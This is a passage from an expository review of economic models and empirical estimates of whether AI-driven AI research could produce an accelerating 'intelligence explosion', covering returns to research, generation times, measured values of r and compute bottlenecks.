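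Both the acceleration and the slowdown are gradual. When *r* is 1.2, each doubling is only 7 per cent shorter than the one before, and the tenth takes more than half as long as the first. The first three doublings take 2.8 units of time in the first row and 3.3 in the last, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. The gap later becomes very large. A billionfold gain, or about 30 doublings, takes 15 times as long with an *r* of 0.8 as with an *r* of 1.2. In the accelerating case, *A* would become infinite after about 15 times the length of the first doubling.

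Whether progress accelerates is also separate from how fast it is. Forethought gives an example where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, but AI software still becomes about 30 times as good in under a year. Forethought guesses that this is similar to the pace at which the best AI systems were improving in 2025 from better software and more hardware combined. Conversely, if *r* were 1.2 but the first doubling took two years, a thousandfold gain would take 15 years.

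### Two feedback loops, or more

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the same condition as a sum of feedback loops. One loop runs directly from the level of technology, *A*, to the pace of further improvement. Its strength is the elasticity of that pace with respect to *A*, with research labour fixed. In Jones's equation this is 1 − β, which is below one whenever ideas get harder to find. The other loop runs through AI's contribution to research, and in the simplest case its strength is λ. Growth accelerates if the two strengths add up to more than one. With a λ of 0.6, the sum is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 if β is 0.5, and 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85 if β is 0.75.

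Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore does not settle the matter. It concerns the first loop, and a sum can be greater than one even if each of its parts is smaller than one. The size of β still matters a great deal. The estimates by Bloom and his colleagues imply an *r* of about 5 for chip density, 0.3 for the US economy and 0.14 for corn yields. If chips could have done all chip design, and twice the density had meant twice as many designers, progress would have accelerated strongly despite the eighteenfold fall in research productivity. In a field like corn breeding, if the number of researchers grew only as fast as yields, it would grow far too slowly to keep up the pace of progress. Thorstad's evidence therefore supports him if AI research is like most fields, but not if it is like chip design.

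Davidson and colleagues give human population as a historical case of feedback outweighing diminishing returns. More people could farm more land and had more ideas about how to farm it, and the extra food supported more people. The population doubled from about 200 million to 400 million between the years 0 and 1100. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The acceleration then ended, as it eventually must in any real process.

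AI could also improve the chips it runs on, or help build more of them. Davidson and colleagues say that the values of *r* for the different loops can be added together. To see why, suppose AI labour is growing at 10 per cent a year, and depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If *r* is 0.8 for software and 0.5 for chips, software improves by 8 per cent a year and chips by 5 per cent. Together they raise the supply of AI labour by about 13 per cent a year, more than the initial 10 per cent, so growth accelerates, although neither loop could achieve this alone. But chip factories take years to build, so this acceleration could be much slower than one that needs only better software.

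### Why Chalmers's designers level off and Jones's researchers do not

Chalmers's line of designers also has a threshold of one. If the elasticity of design capacity stays at any fixed value below one, intelligence levels off, whereas if *r* is 0.8, growth slows but *A* eventually passes any level.

Chalmers and Jones measure different things. Chalmers's design capacity measures the best system a designer can build, however long it takes. Once that system is built, further progress depends entirely on how much better the designer's successor is. Jones's equation describes how much a group of researchers adds in a given time, and whatever they add stays in use. A team that never becomes more capable still makes improvements every year that build on earlier ones, so even a fixed human workforce would eventually push *A* past any level, though very slowly.

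We can put Jones's researchers into Chalmers's terms by giving every generation the same deadline, the time the first generation takes to double *A*. If *r* is 0.8, *A* grows by 87 per cent in the second generation, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.9. If the elasticity stayed at exactly 0.9, *A* would level off at 1,024 times its starting level. But the elasticity rises a little with every generation, reaching about 0.97 by the twentieth, and approaches one without reaching it. The gains therefore shrink more and more gradually, and *A* has no upper limit, just as it would have none if the gains were 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent and so on. If *r* is 1.2, the elasticity is above one from the beginning. With a fixed deadline, then, the two thresholds coincide, and the models differ only below them, where *A* levels off if the elasticity is constant but keeps growing without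 limit in Jones's model.

Ord notes that the lack of a ceiling is a by-product of the simple form of Jones's equation, in which diminishing returns work the same way at every scale and so can never halt progress by themselves. Slightly more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling, so the lack of one in Jones's equation is not a discovery about AI.

Whether Jones's equation or Chalmers's definition fits better depends on what is improving. Jones's equation suits efficiency, because engineers who find a faster algorithm can keep it and look for the next one. It is less clear that intelligence accumulates in the same way. A research team might be unable to think of a much better kind of mind however many years it spent on the problem. Of the two, only Chalmers's definition allows for this possibility.

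### More researchers or better ones

The step from Jones's equation to acceleration depends on *L* = *C* · *A*, which treats improvements in AI as increases in the number of AI systems. When *A* doubles, the same computers can run twice as many systems, each as intelligent as before. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He suggests that it may be a lower bound on what would happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that brought faster progress.

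The model therefore neither depends on nor supports the proportionality thesis. Even if no system could ever design one more intelligent than itself, an *r* above one would still give an enormous and fast-growing population of AI researchers, as in Chalmers's fallback argument about speed and numbers. The model is also not a direct answer to Thorstad, who defines the hypothesis he rejects as a claim about the general intelligence of artificial agents.

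Davidson and Houlden try to include intelligence by converting it into an equivalent number of copies. If making AI systems more capable speeds up AI progress by as much as doubling the number of copies would, they say that software has doubled. This puts every kind of improvement on one scale, which, unlike most measures of intelligence, is chosen for its relevance to AI research. But the conversion requires assumptions about how many extra copies a gain in capability is worth, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that theirs are speculative. For some kinds of work, it may be that no number of extra copies could match a more capable system, just as Yudkowsky remarked that no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual output. If AI research contains problems like that, a model that converts intelligence into extra copies will underestimate what smarter systems could do and overestimate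 what more copies could do.

Even if AI systems become no more intelligent, efficiency gains can speed up progress more when they are used to run the systems faster than when they are used to run more of them. This is because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and making a researcher think faster adds no such duplication. Davidson and Houlden consider replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Under their median assumptions, which allow for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments, the greater numbers speed up software progress 2.8-fold and the greater speed 5.5-fold. In the simpler model without experiments, putting all gains into speed would be equivalent to a λ of one. A β of 0.75 would then give an *r* of 1.33 instead of 0.8, and growth would accelerate. How far AI labour can make up for a shortage of other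 inputs, such as computing power for experiments, is a separate question.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish efficiency from capability. They define algorithmic efficiency by the amount of computing it takes to train a model to a given level, and report that the amount needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Capabilities depend on this efficiency and on the computing power used for training. To get the strength of the feedback loop, they multiply two elasticities, which measure how much a gain in efficiency raises capabilities and how much a gain in capabilities speeds up research. This allows for a case that the simple model leaves out, in which efficiency accelerates while capabilities do not, because each further gain in efficiency adds less to what AI systems can do.

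### Faster than exponential without becoming infinite

In Jones's equation, any *r* above one makes growth singular, meaning that *A* becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this conclusion depends on the equation's form. He replaces the power of *A* with an arbitrary function, so that d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), and asks how long *A* takes to become infinite. Each small increase in *A* takes a time equal to its size divided by *f*(*A*). Growth is singular if the sum of these times is finite as *A* goes to infinity.

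The sum can be infinite even if growth is faster than any exponential. Ord's example is

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

Here the percentage growth rate is the logarithm of *A*, so it rises without limit as *A* grows. But *A* is finite at every date. If it starts at 10, it is about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. The logarithm of *A* grows exponentially, so *A* itself is the exponential of an exponential.

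This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. Ord finds that plausible but admits that the conditions are narrow. If fishing-out or duplication were even slightly stronger, growth would no longer be faster than exponential. The example shows only that growth can accelerate without a singularity. The reason to expect this in practice is that feedback takes time.

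### Generation time

All these equations assume that an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In reality, people or AI systems first have to design a new system, train it and put it to work. The generation time is the length of this cycle.

If every cycle takes the same time, singular growth is impossible, because only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose *A* starts at 1. If it grows continuously at a rate of *A*² per unit of time, it becomes infinite after one unit. If it instead increases by *A*² at the end of each cycle, it goes through 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and so on, growing faster and faster but always remaining finite.

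The same happens with an *r* of 1.2 and a λ of 0.6. In the continuous version, *A* becomes infinite after about 15 times as long as the first doubling takes. If improvements take effect only at the end of fixed-length cycles, and the first cycle doubles *A*, then *A* has grown about ten-millionfold after 15 cycles. The growth rate is still rising then, so progress accelerates even though the delay prevents *A* from becoming infinite in finite time.

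Growth is singular only if the cycles shorten quickly enough. Ord gives the example of a sequence that Yudkowsky described in 1996 and that Ord credits to Solomonoff. Each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, so an infinite number of cycles fits into four years.

Infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time only if the cycles shorten fast enough. Suppose the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. More than 12,000 cycles then fit into the first ten years, but no finite period is long enough for all of them. If cycle times instead fall with the square of the cycle's number, to a quarter of a year, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, all the cycles fit into about 20 months. The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same difference in an earlier version of this model, where a singularity occurs if machine speed rises with the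 square of the number of generations, but not if it rises only in proportion to that number.

Ord turns this into a theorem. When improvement comes in cycles, growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. *A* grows without limit as the number of cycles increases.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If the generation time of the *n*th cycle falls as 1/*n*, growth is not singular even if each cycle multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. If it falls slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, growth is singular even if the *n*th cycle adds only 1/*n* to *A*.

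The size of each improvement matters surprisingly little for singular growth, although much of the debate about proportionality concerns it. At one generation per second, the series with gains of 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent and so on needs nearly two trillion years for a hundredfold gain. But if the first generation took a month and each later one took half as long as the last, the series would be over in two months, and intelligence would have passed every level. On the same schedule, the series that levels off would also be over in two months, but with intelligence only 21 per cent above its starting level.

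### When cycles cannot get any shorter

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI system can take just seconds to redesign its own scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. But scaffolding is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects improvements from that loop alone to run out quickly.

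A minimum generation time keeps the halving sequence from reaching infinite speed. Suppose no doubling of computer speed can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. At four years, when speed would otherwise have become infinite, it has risen only 64-fold. It then keeps doubling every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year. This growth is exponential and no longer accelerating, but it is far faster than the exponential growth before the acceleration.

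Ord thinks an explosion might begin with human researchers sustaining ordinary exponential growth. As AI took over more of the work, the cycles would get shorter and growth would accelerate. Once the cycles reached their minimum length, growth would become exponential again, at a faster rate, and later slow down as AI approached some limit. This second exponential phase requires each cycle to improve AI by the same percentage. If the percentage kept rising, growth would continue to accelerate, as it does in the fixed cycles with an *r* of 1.2. If each cycle added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear.

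Training is one of the longer parts of the cycle, since the largest models can take months to train. Forethought argues that developers could shorten training by giving up some of the improvement in each generation. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could cut the training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. This is compatible with Ord's view that training time would eventually reach a minimum, because self-sustaining acceleration could make progress much faster before then.

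How much the minimum generation time matters depends on the definition of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, and call the weaker process "self-sustaining acceleration". If Ord is right about generation times, there will be no explosion in their sense, at least as long as each cycle can add only a finite amount. But Good and Chalmers needed only a large gain within a reasonable time, and doubling every month would give a hundredfold gain in under seven months. Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and growth followed the same curve as before, the world would make a decade's progress every year.

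### What a few years of data can show

The outcome therefore depends on all future generation times as well as all future returns. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about how *A* relates to its rate of improvement, the returns over a finite period are not enough to confirm or rule out an explosion.

Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure will be finite on every date. But someone who assumed that growth depends on a power of *A*, as in Jones's equation, would infer from the same figures that it was heading for infinity at a finite date. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero doesn't show that growth is singular either. It can shrink because each cycle brings a larger improvement, even when the cycles stay the same length and singular growth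 is therefore impossible. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI developers to report their generation times, meaning the length of each cycle.

An *r* measured today has a similar limitation, because *r* can fall as software improves. In Davidson and Houlden's model, software has a ceiling, and *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 30 doublings away, it drops to one after five doublings, a 32-fold gain, and progress slows down from then on. If it starts at 2 with the same ceiling, progress accelerates for 15 doublings, a gain of more than 30,000-fold. Progress accelerates at first in both cases, so how far *r* exceeds one and how fast it falls matter as much as whether it exceeds one.

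## Measured returns to AI research

The parameter *r* is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate it before AI takes over AI research, because humans have supplied that effort for decades. Since 2024, several groups have estimated *r* from the historical record. Most of their central estimates lie between 0.8 and 2, and almost all the error ranges include 1, the threshold for acceleration.

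### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli estimates that the amount of work AI does per unit of computing has grown about 2.5-fold a year. He measures research effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency has therefore doubled about 1.33 times a year and staff numbers about 1.24 times, so *r* is 1.33 ÷ 1.24, or 1.07. Yearly staff numbers can stand in for cumulative effort because both double at the same rate when growth is steady.

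In Jones's equation, steady growth in research effort eventually makes efficiency grow *r* times as fast as effort, so dividing efficiency's growth rate by effort's gives *r*. Until then, the ratio can be far from *r*.

Suppose the true value of *r* is 1.2 (with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5), and research effort has long grown at 10 per cent a year and efficiency at 12 per cent. If effort suddenly starts growing at 86 per cent a year, compounded continuously, efficiency's growth rate takes years to catch up. Dividing efficiency's growth rate by effort's during that time underestimates *r*, giving 0.14 immediately after the change, 0.46 after three years, 0.76 after five and 1.15 after ten.

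Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown rapidly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so ratios from the years since then may be too low. Headcount also misses any research that AI does, which makes the ratios too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by OpenAI that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. They think the ratio was a reasonable guide while progress was smooth, but do not expect it to remain one if AI speeds up its own development.

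### From chess programs to language models

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho began this work in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change and estimate how many rating points it adds. Extra computing time also adds rating points, so the researchers could convert each improvement into the computing it saves. They used the number of tests as their measure of research effort. They estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is just below the threshold, but the true value could still be above it.

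Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises this work and gives results for four other kinds of software. The median estimates were all above one, though again not by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI put more weight on the chess result because the data for the other fields were much worse. The researchers had only one average growth rate for efficiency in each field, which they used to narrow a broad range of possible values, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers.

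Erdil and colleagues also report that often no available measure of research effort explains a technology's history significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Effort surely does have an effect, but the data are frequently too poor to show it.

Later estimates have replaced the chess figure as a guide to AI, because a chess program is a poor proxy for a language model. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, used a value of about 1.25 from the 2024 results for software in general. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the 2024 method to language models in 2025. Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, mainly concerns inference (running a trained model). Inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of computers can run, so it is closer than training efficiency to what the theory requires.

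| Source | What improves | Measure of effort | Method | *r* | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | Tests of proposed changes | Model fitted to a time series | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Training efficiency in computer vision | Authors of papers | Update on one growth rate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Forethought | AI software, including new capabilities | Mainly researchers | Several fields, plus judgement | – | 1–4 |
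| Davidson and Houlden | The same, with computing held fixed | Researchers | Computer vision, plus judgement | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | Update on one growth rate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | Update on one growth rate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training efficiency of language models | Staff and computing | Ratio of growth rates | 1 | – |
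| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mainly inference efficiency | Staff | Ratio of growth rates | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, while Davidson and Houlden simply set their limits at a third of the central value and three times it.

The eight rows are also not all independent measurements. Several draw on computer vision, which partly explains why they agree on values slightly above one. Forethought's estimate and Davidson and Houlden's both start from the 1.4 for computer vision, Ho and Whitfill estimated the same field again, and it makes up a sixth of Tadepalli's efficiency figure.

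### Adjustments up and down

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report, thought that 1.4 was too low for AI software as a whole because it covers training efficiency but not later improvements, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, which multiply the gains from training. They allowed up to a factor of two for this and suggested perhaps another factor of two for software that makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. This gave them a best guess of about 1 to 4.

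As a rough check, they looked at algorithms of every kind. The median algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. These rates imply an *r* of about 4, a figure they advised taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

They then cut the range substantially, to about 0.5 to 2. All the data come from decades in which researchers had more computing power every year, whereas a software intelligence explosion has to happen on fixed hardware.

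Davidson and Houlden turned these considerations into a calculation:

| Adjustment | Reason | *r* afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| × 2 | Better training gives more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Improvements made after training | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | New hardware no longer opens up new easy discoveries | 1.7 |
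| − 0.5 | Returns fall as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The final estimate is close to the initial one only because large, guessed adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The factor of two for capabilities, for example, is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 gives an *r* of 1.0, using 2.5 gives 1.5, and leaving out the capabilities factor gives about 0.6.

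That last figure is lower than Davidson and Houlden's own estimate for efficiency alone, which is 1 to 2 and leaves out the three downward adjustments in the table. Whether *r* is above one therefore depends heavily on how many extra copies of an AI system a gain in its ability is worth, which is another form of the old question of how to measure intelligence.

### How far and how fast

Davidson and Houlden used their estimate in a simulation that starts when 30 much faster AI systems can replace each human researcher. The simulation holds computing fixed and draws values at random for the main unknowns:

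- The immediate speed-up in software progress is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. They settled on this after looking at surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model, most of which suggested a larger speed-up.
- *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6 and falls as software nears its ceiling.
- The ceiling is 6 to 16 factors of ten away in training efficiency. They call this range a massive uncertainty.
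- Doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by between 11 and 52 per cent, with a median of 23 per cent.

The results are in years of AI progress at the recent pace. Three years of progress took AI from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT. Assuming half of recent progress came from software, software alone has to make six years of its usual progress to produce three years of overall progress.

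The table compares the results with a much simpler calculation that keeps the same immediate speed-ups but assumes a constant pace afterwards and no ceiling.

| Outcome | Simulation | Constant pace after the speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

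The yearly results are almost the same in both columns. They depend mainly on the assumed speed-up and are not evidence that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration. Acceleration matters for the shorter, more intense bursts, which are either twice as likely in the simulation or occur only in it.

When every unknown is set to its median, each doubling of software speeds up progress by only about 3.5 per cent, and *r* falls to one after a roughly 70-fold gain in training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as usual and might be more than ten times as fast, but that a 30-fold speed-up would require a major change in how AI works.

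Two variants of the simulation support this. Including the time needed to retrain models hardly changes the results. If AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, partly because this variant starts earlier, when the assumed returns are higher and the ceiling is further away.

### Which gains in efficiency count

Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have been improving, and *r* is proportional to that rate. Tadepalli's figure of 2.5-fold a year is a weighted average of four estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues list a much higher estimate. The table divides each of these figures by the same growth in staff.

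| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | *r* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All algorithmic progress in AI, highest estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |
| Inference at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Training in computer vision | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

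The inference figure measures the right thing but comes from the falling prices of a few models over about a year and a half. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, more than knowing all his other inputs combined.

The lowest figure comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for an estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without various improvements and compared how much computing each needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements cut the computing needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate savings gave an expected 21.7-fold gain, but all the improvements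 together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

Most of the remaining progress came from changes that save more computing as models get larger. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extrapolating to the amounts of computing in use in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, and this switch and a better balance between model size and training data explained all but a factor of 2.6 of it.

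Measured progress therefore depends on which model is used as the baseline. A company that trained ever larger Transformers without changing the design would appear to make steady algorithmic progress compared with an LSTM, but none compared with an earlier Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that most of the measured trend may come from growing computing budgets rather than new ideas. If so, the trend would weaken in a software intelligence explosion, where computing power is fixed.

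An *r* of 0.1 is probably too low. The Transformer was a real discovery, and a company with fixed hardware would still have gained its full benefit at that hardware's scale. The models in these experiments also had at most 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are long extrapolations. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same work as growth of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. With Tadepalli's figure for staff, these rates give an *r* of about 0.5 and 1.1 respectively.

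Whitfill has argued that the 22,000-fold estimate may be about ten times too high, because part of the measured gain came from growth in computing rather than better algorithms. But correcting a tenfold error would lower the yearly growth rate over the eleven years, and so *r*, by less than a quarter.

### Whose effort to count

Estimates of research effort vary just as much. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year. Dividing his efficiency figure by this rate gives an *r* of about 4.4 instead of 1.07. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a new field, a narrow count of researchers often grows far faster than a broad one because it starts from a much lower base.

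Neither company staff nor all AI researchers is clearly the right group to count. AI companies use ideas from universities and from other branches of AI. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which Ho and Whitfill trace to work in computer vision. Counting only company staff leaves that effort out, and if effort elsewhere grew more slowly, the resulting estimate of *r* is too low. But counting every AI researcher includes many people whose work never affected language models. Staff numbers also include people who do no research, and a new recruit may contribute less than an early one.

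Ho and Whitfill's estimate of *r* for language models depends heavily on how they measure research input. They get 1.89 when they use the number of published papers. They get 0.96 when they use a combined measure of OpenAI's staff and computing, which grew about 3.2-fold a year while efficiency grew about threefold.

### Growing hardware and a new kind of researcher

Larger computers may have made discoveries easier as well as experiments cheaper. Each time hardware grew, researchers could look for algorithms that worked only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy ones. Davidson and Houlden account for this with a factor of 9/16, the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition took to double. The estimate they started from was nine months, while OpenAI, which measured progress at one fixed level of performance, found 16 months.

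Cunningham and colleagues point out that the causation could also run the other way. Companies that expected to have more computing power every year had little reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed amount. If hardware stopped growing, researchers might find improvements that nobody has had a reason to seek. The historical record can't settle this, because modern AI research has never gone long without growing hardware.

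The allowance for experiments is just as uncertain. Davidson and Houlden lowered *r* by only a quarter to account for experimental computing no longer growing. They argued that the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and that these runs grew along with companies' computing, so companies could not run many more of them. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on computing. In a standard economic model, *r* then falls by two thirds when computing is fixed, which reduces their estimates from 1.89 and 1.26 to about 0.6 and 0.4. Replacing Davidson and Houlden's one-quarter cut with a two-thirds cut would reduce their result from 1.2 to about 0.5.

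Even a perfect estimate of past returns might not apply to AI researchers. Economists designed Jones's equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, research labour would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so under it, enough of them could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. But real researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

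This criticism makes fast progress less likely than the equation implies, but AI researchers could have higher returns than human researchers if they become much more capable.

### Experiments that would help

Ho and Whitfill conclude that theory and existing data have yielded most of what they can, and that the next step should be experiments. They propose three kinds:

- **Separating data from algorithms.** Researchers would train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data to see which produced the improvement. If most progress has come from better data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, although AI might also become good at producing data.
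- **Randomising computing budgets.** Research teams would receive different amounts of computing by lot. If teams with little computing still found good algorithms, a fixed supply would be less of an obstacle.
- **Testing small discoveries at large scale.** Researchers would take algorithms that work in small training runs and try them in larger ones. If success at small scale reliably carried over, AI researchers could learn a lot from cheap experiments.

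Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well as computing. Because this would be expensive with human teams, they propose using AI systems as the workers. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing and with both. Finally, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much computing they used to train their recent models, since estimates of efficiency growth after 2024 are uncertain without it.

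The randomised experiments could show whether past estimates of *r* will apply when hardware stops growing, which more years of company data cannot show while hardware is still growing. But the work on carrying discoveries over to the largest models needs computing power that only a few companies have. The experiments would also not show how *r* changes once AI systems are much more capable than the ones tested.

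### What values near one support

These estimates test the proportionality thesis only indirectly. If every generation has the same deadline, an *r* of at least one means that the thesis holds for the amount of research AI can do on fixed hardware. Whether it holds for intelligence itself also depends on assumptions such as Davidson and Houlden's factor of two.

Very steep diminishing returns to research effort are unlikely for this narrower capacity, though the evidence does not exclude them. The central estimates for software are several times those for corn yields (0.14) and the US economy (0.3), so Thorstad's general pattern is a poor guide to AI research unless the gains that depend on growing hardware disappear. The estimates do not justify confidence that *r* is either above or below one.

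How much this matters depends on the size of the improvement. With λ at 0.6, a hundredfold gain in efficiency takes 5.5 times as long as the first doubling if *r* is 1.2, and 9.1 times as long if *r* is 0.8. A hundredfold gain could therefore come soon after AI takes over research even if *r* is slightly below one, provided that the first doubling is quick. With an *r* of 0.4, however, the same gain would take about 72 times as long as the first doubling. For a billionfold gain, even the difference between 0.8 and 1.2 is decisive, if *r* stays constant for that long.

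## Bottlenecks and ceilings

The simplest model assumes that research needs only AI labour, so progress accelerates when *r* is above one. Real AI research also needs computing power for experiments, training data and, for now, human researchers. Making an AI system more intelligent does not by itself increase the supply of these. A large gain in intelligence might therefore produce only a small gain in the ability to design AI systems, even if good ideas did not become harder to find.

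### The slowest component

Thorstad takes the simplest case from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. An algorithm consists of components such as searching, calculating and storing results. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the components without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole algorithm can become only ten times faster. (This assumes that the components take equal time and run one after another.)

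The same arithmetic applies to a research project that takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. At a hundred times the speed it takes 10.9 days, and it can never take less than 10. The elasticity of research speed with respect to thinking speed falls from 0.9 at the original speed to 0.47 at ten times that speed and 0.08 at a hundred times. So a bottleneck can cause steep diminishing returns even if ideas don't get harder to find.

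Thorstad expects bottlenecks in both software and hardware. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for so long that some of these methods may be close to the best possible performance. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he does not think anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. He thinks a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process.

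That seems right, but how much it slows depends on the share of the work that can't be sped up. If the share is 1 per cent instead of 10, the limit is a hundredfold speedup, and if AI keeps reducing the share, the limit keeps rising. Researchers can also reorganise the work. A designer who can better predict which experiments will fail can run fewer, which might cut the ten days of waiting to five. Thorstad's arithmetic leaves this out because it is based on the assumption that thinking can't replace any experiments.

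### Can thinking replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises the cost of a given amount of research will use σ per cent more computing per researcher. If σ is zero, research needs researchers and computing in fixed proportions. Economists call the inputs complements if σ is below one and substitutes if above one.

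The standard formula for combining computing *K* and labour *L* into research effort, if both matter equally at the start, is

effort = (½*K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The table uses this formula to show what happens if AI greatly increases labour while computing stays fixed. All three quantities start at 1.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
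| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | unlimited |
| 2.58 | 35 | unlimited |

Below one, even unlimited labour cannot raise research effort past a fixed level. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations in all, each covering one company in one year. If companies keep their costs as low as possible, then

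ln(*K*/*H*) = σ · ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

where *K* is computing used for research, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the average wage and *p* is the price of computing. The slope of the line through the data is therefore an estimate of σ.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and labour is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. If the two had been complements, cheap computing would have made staff the scarce input, and a growing share of the budgets would have gone to wages.

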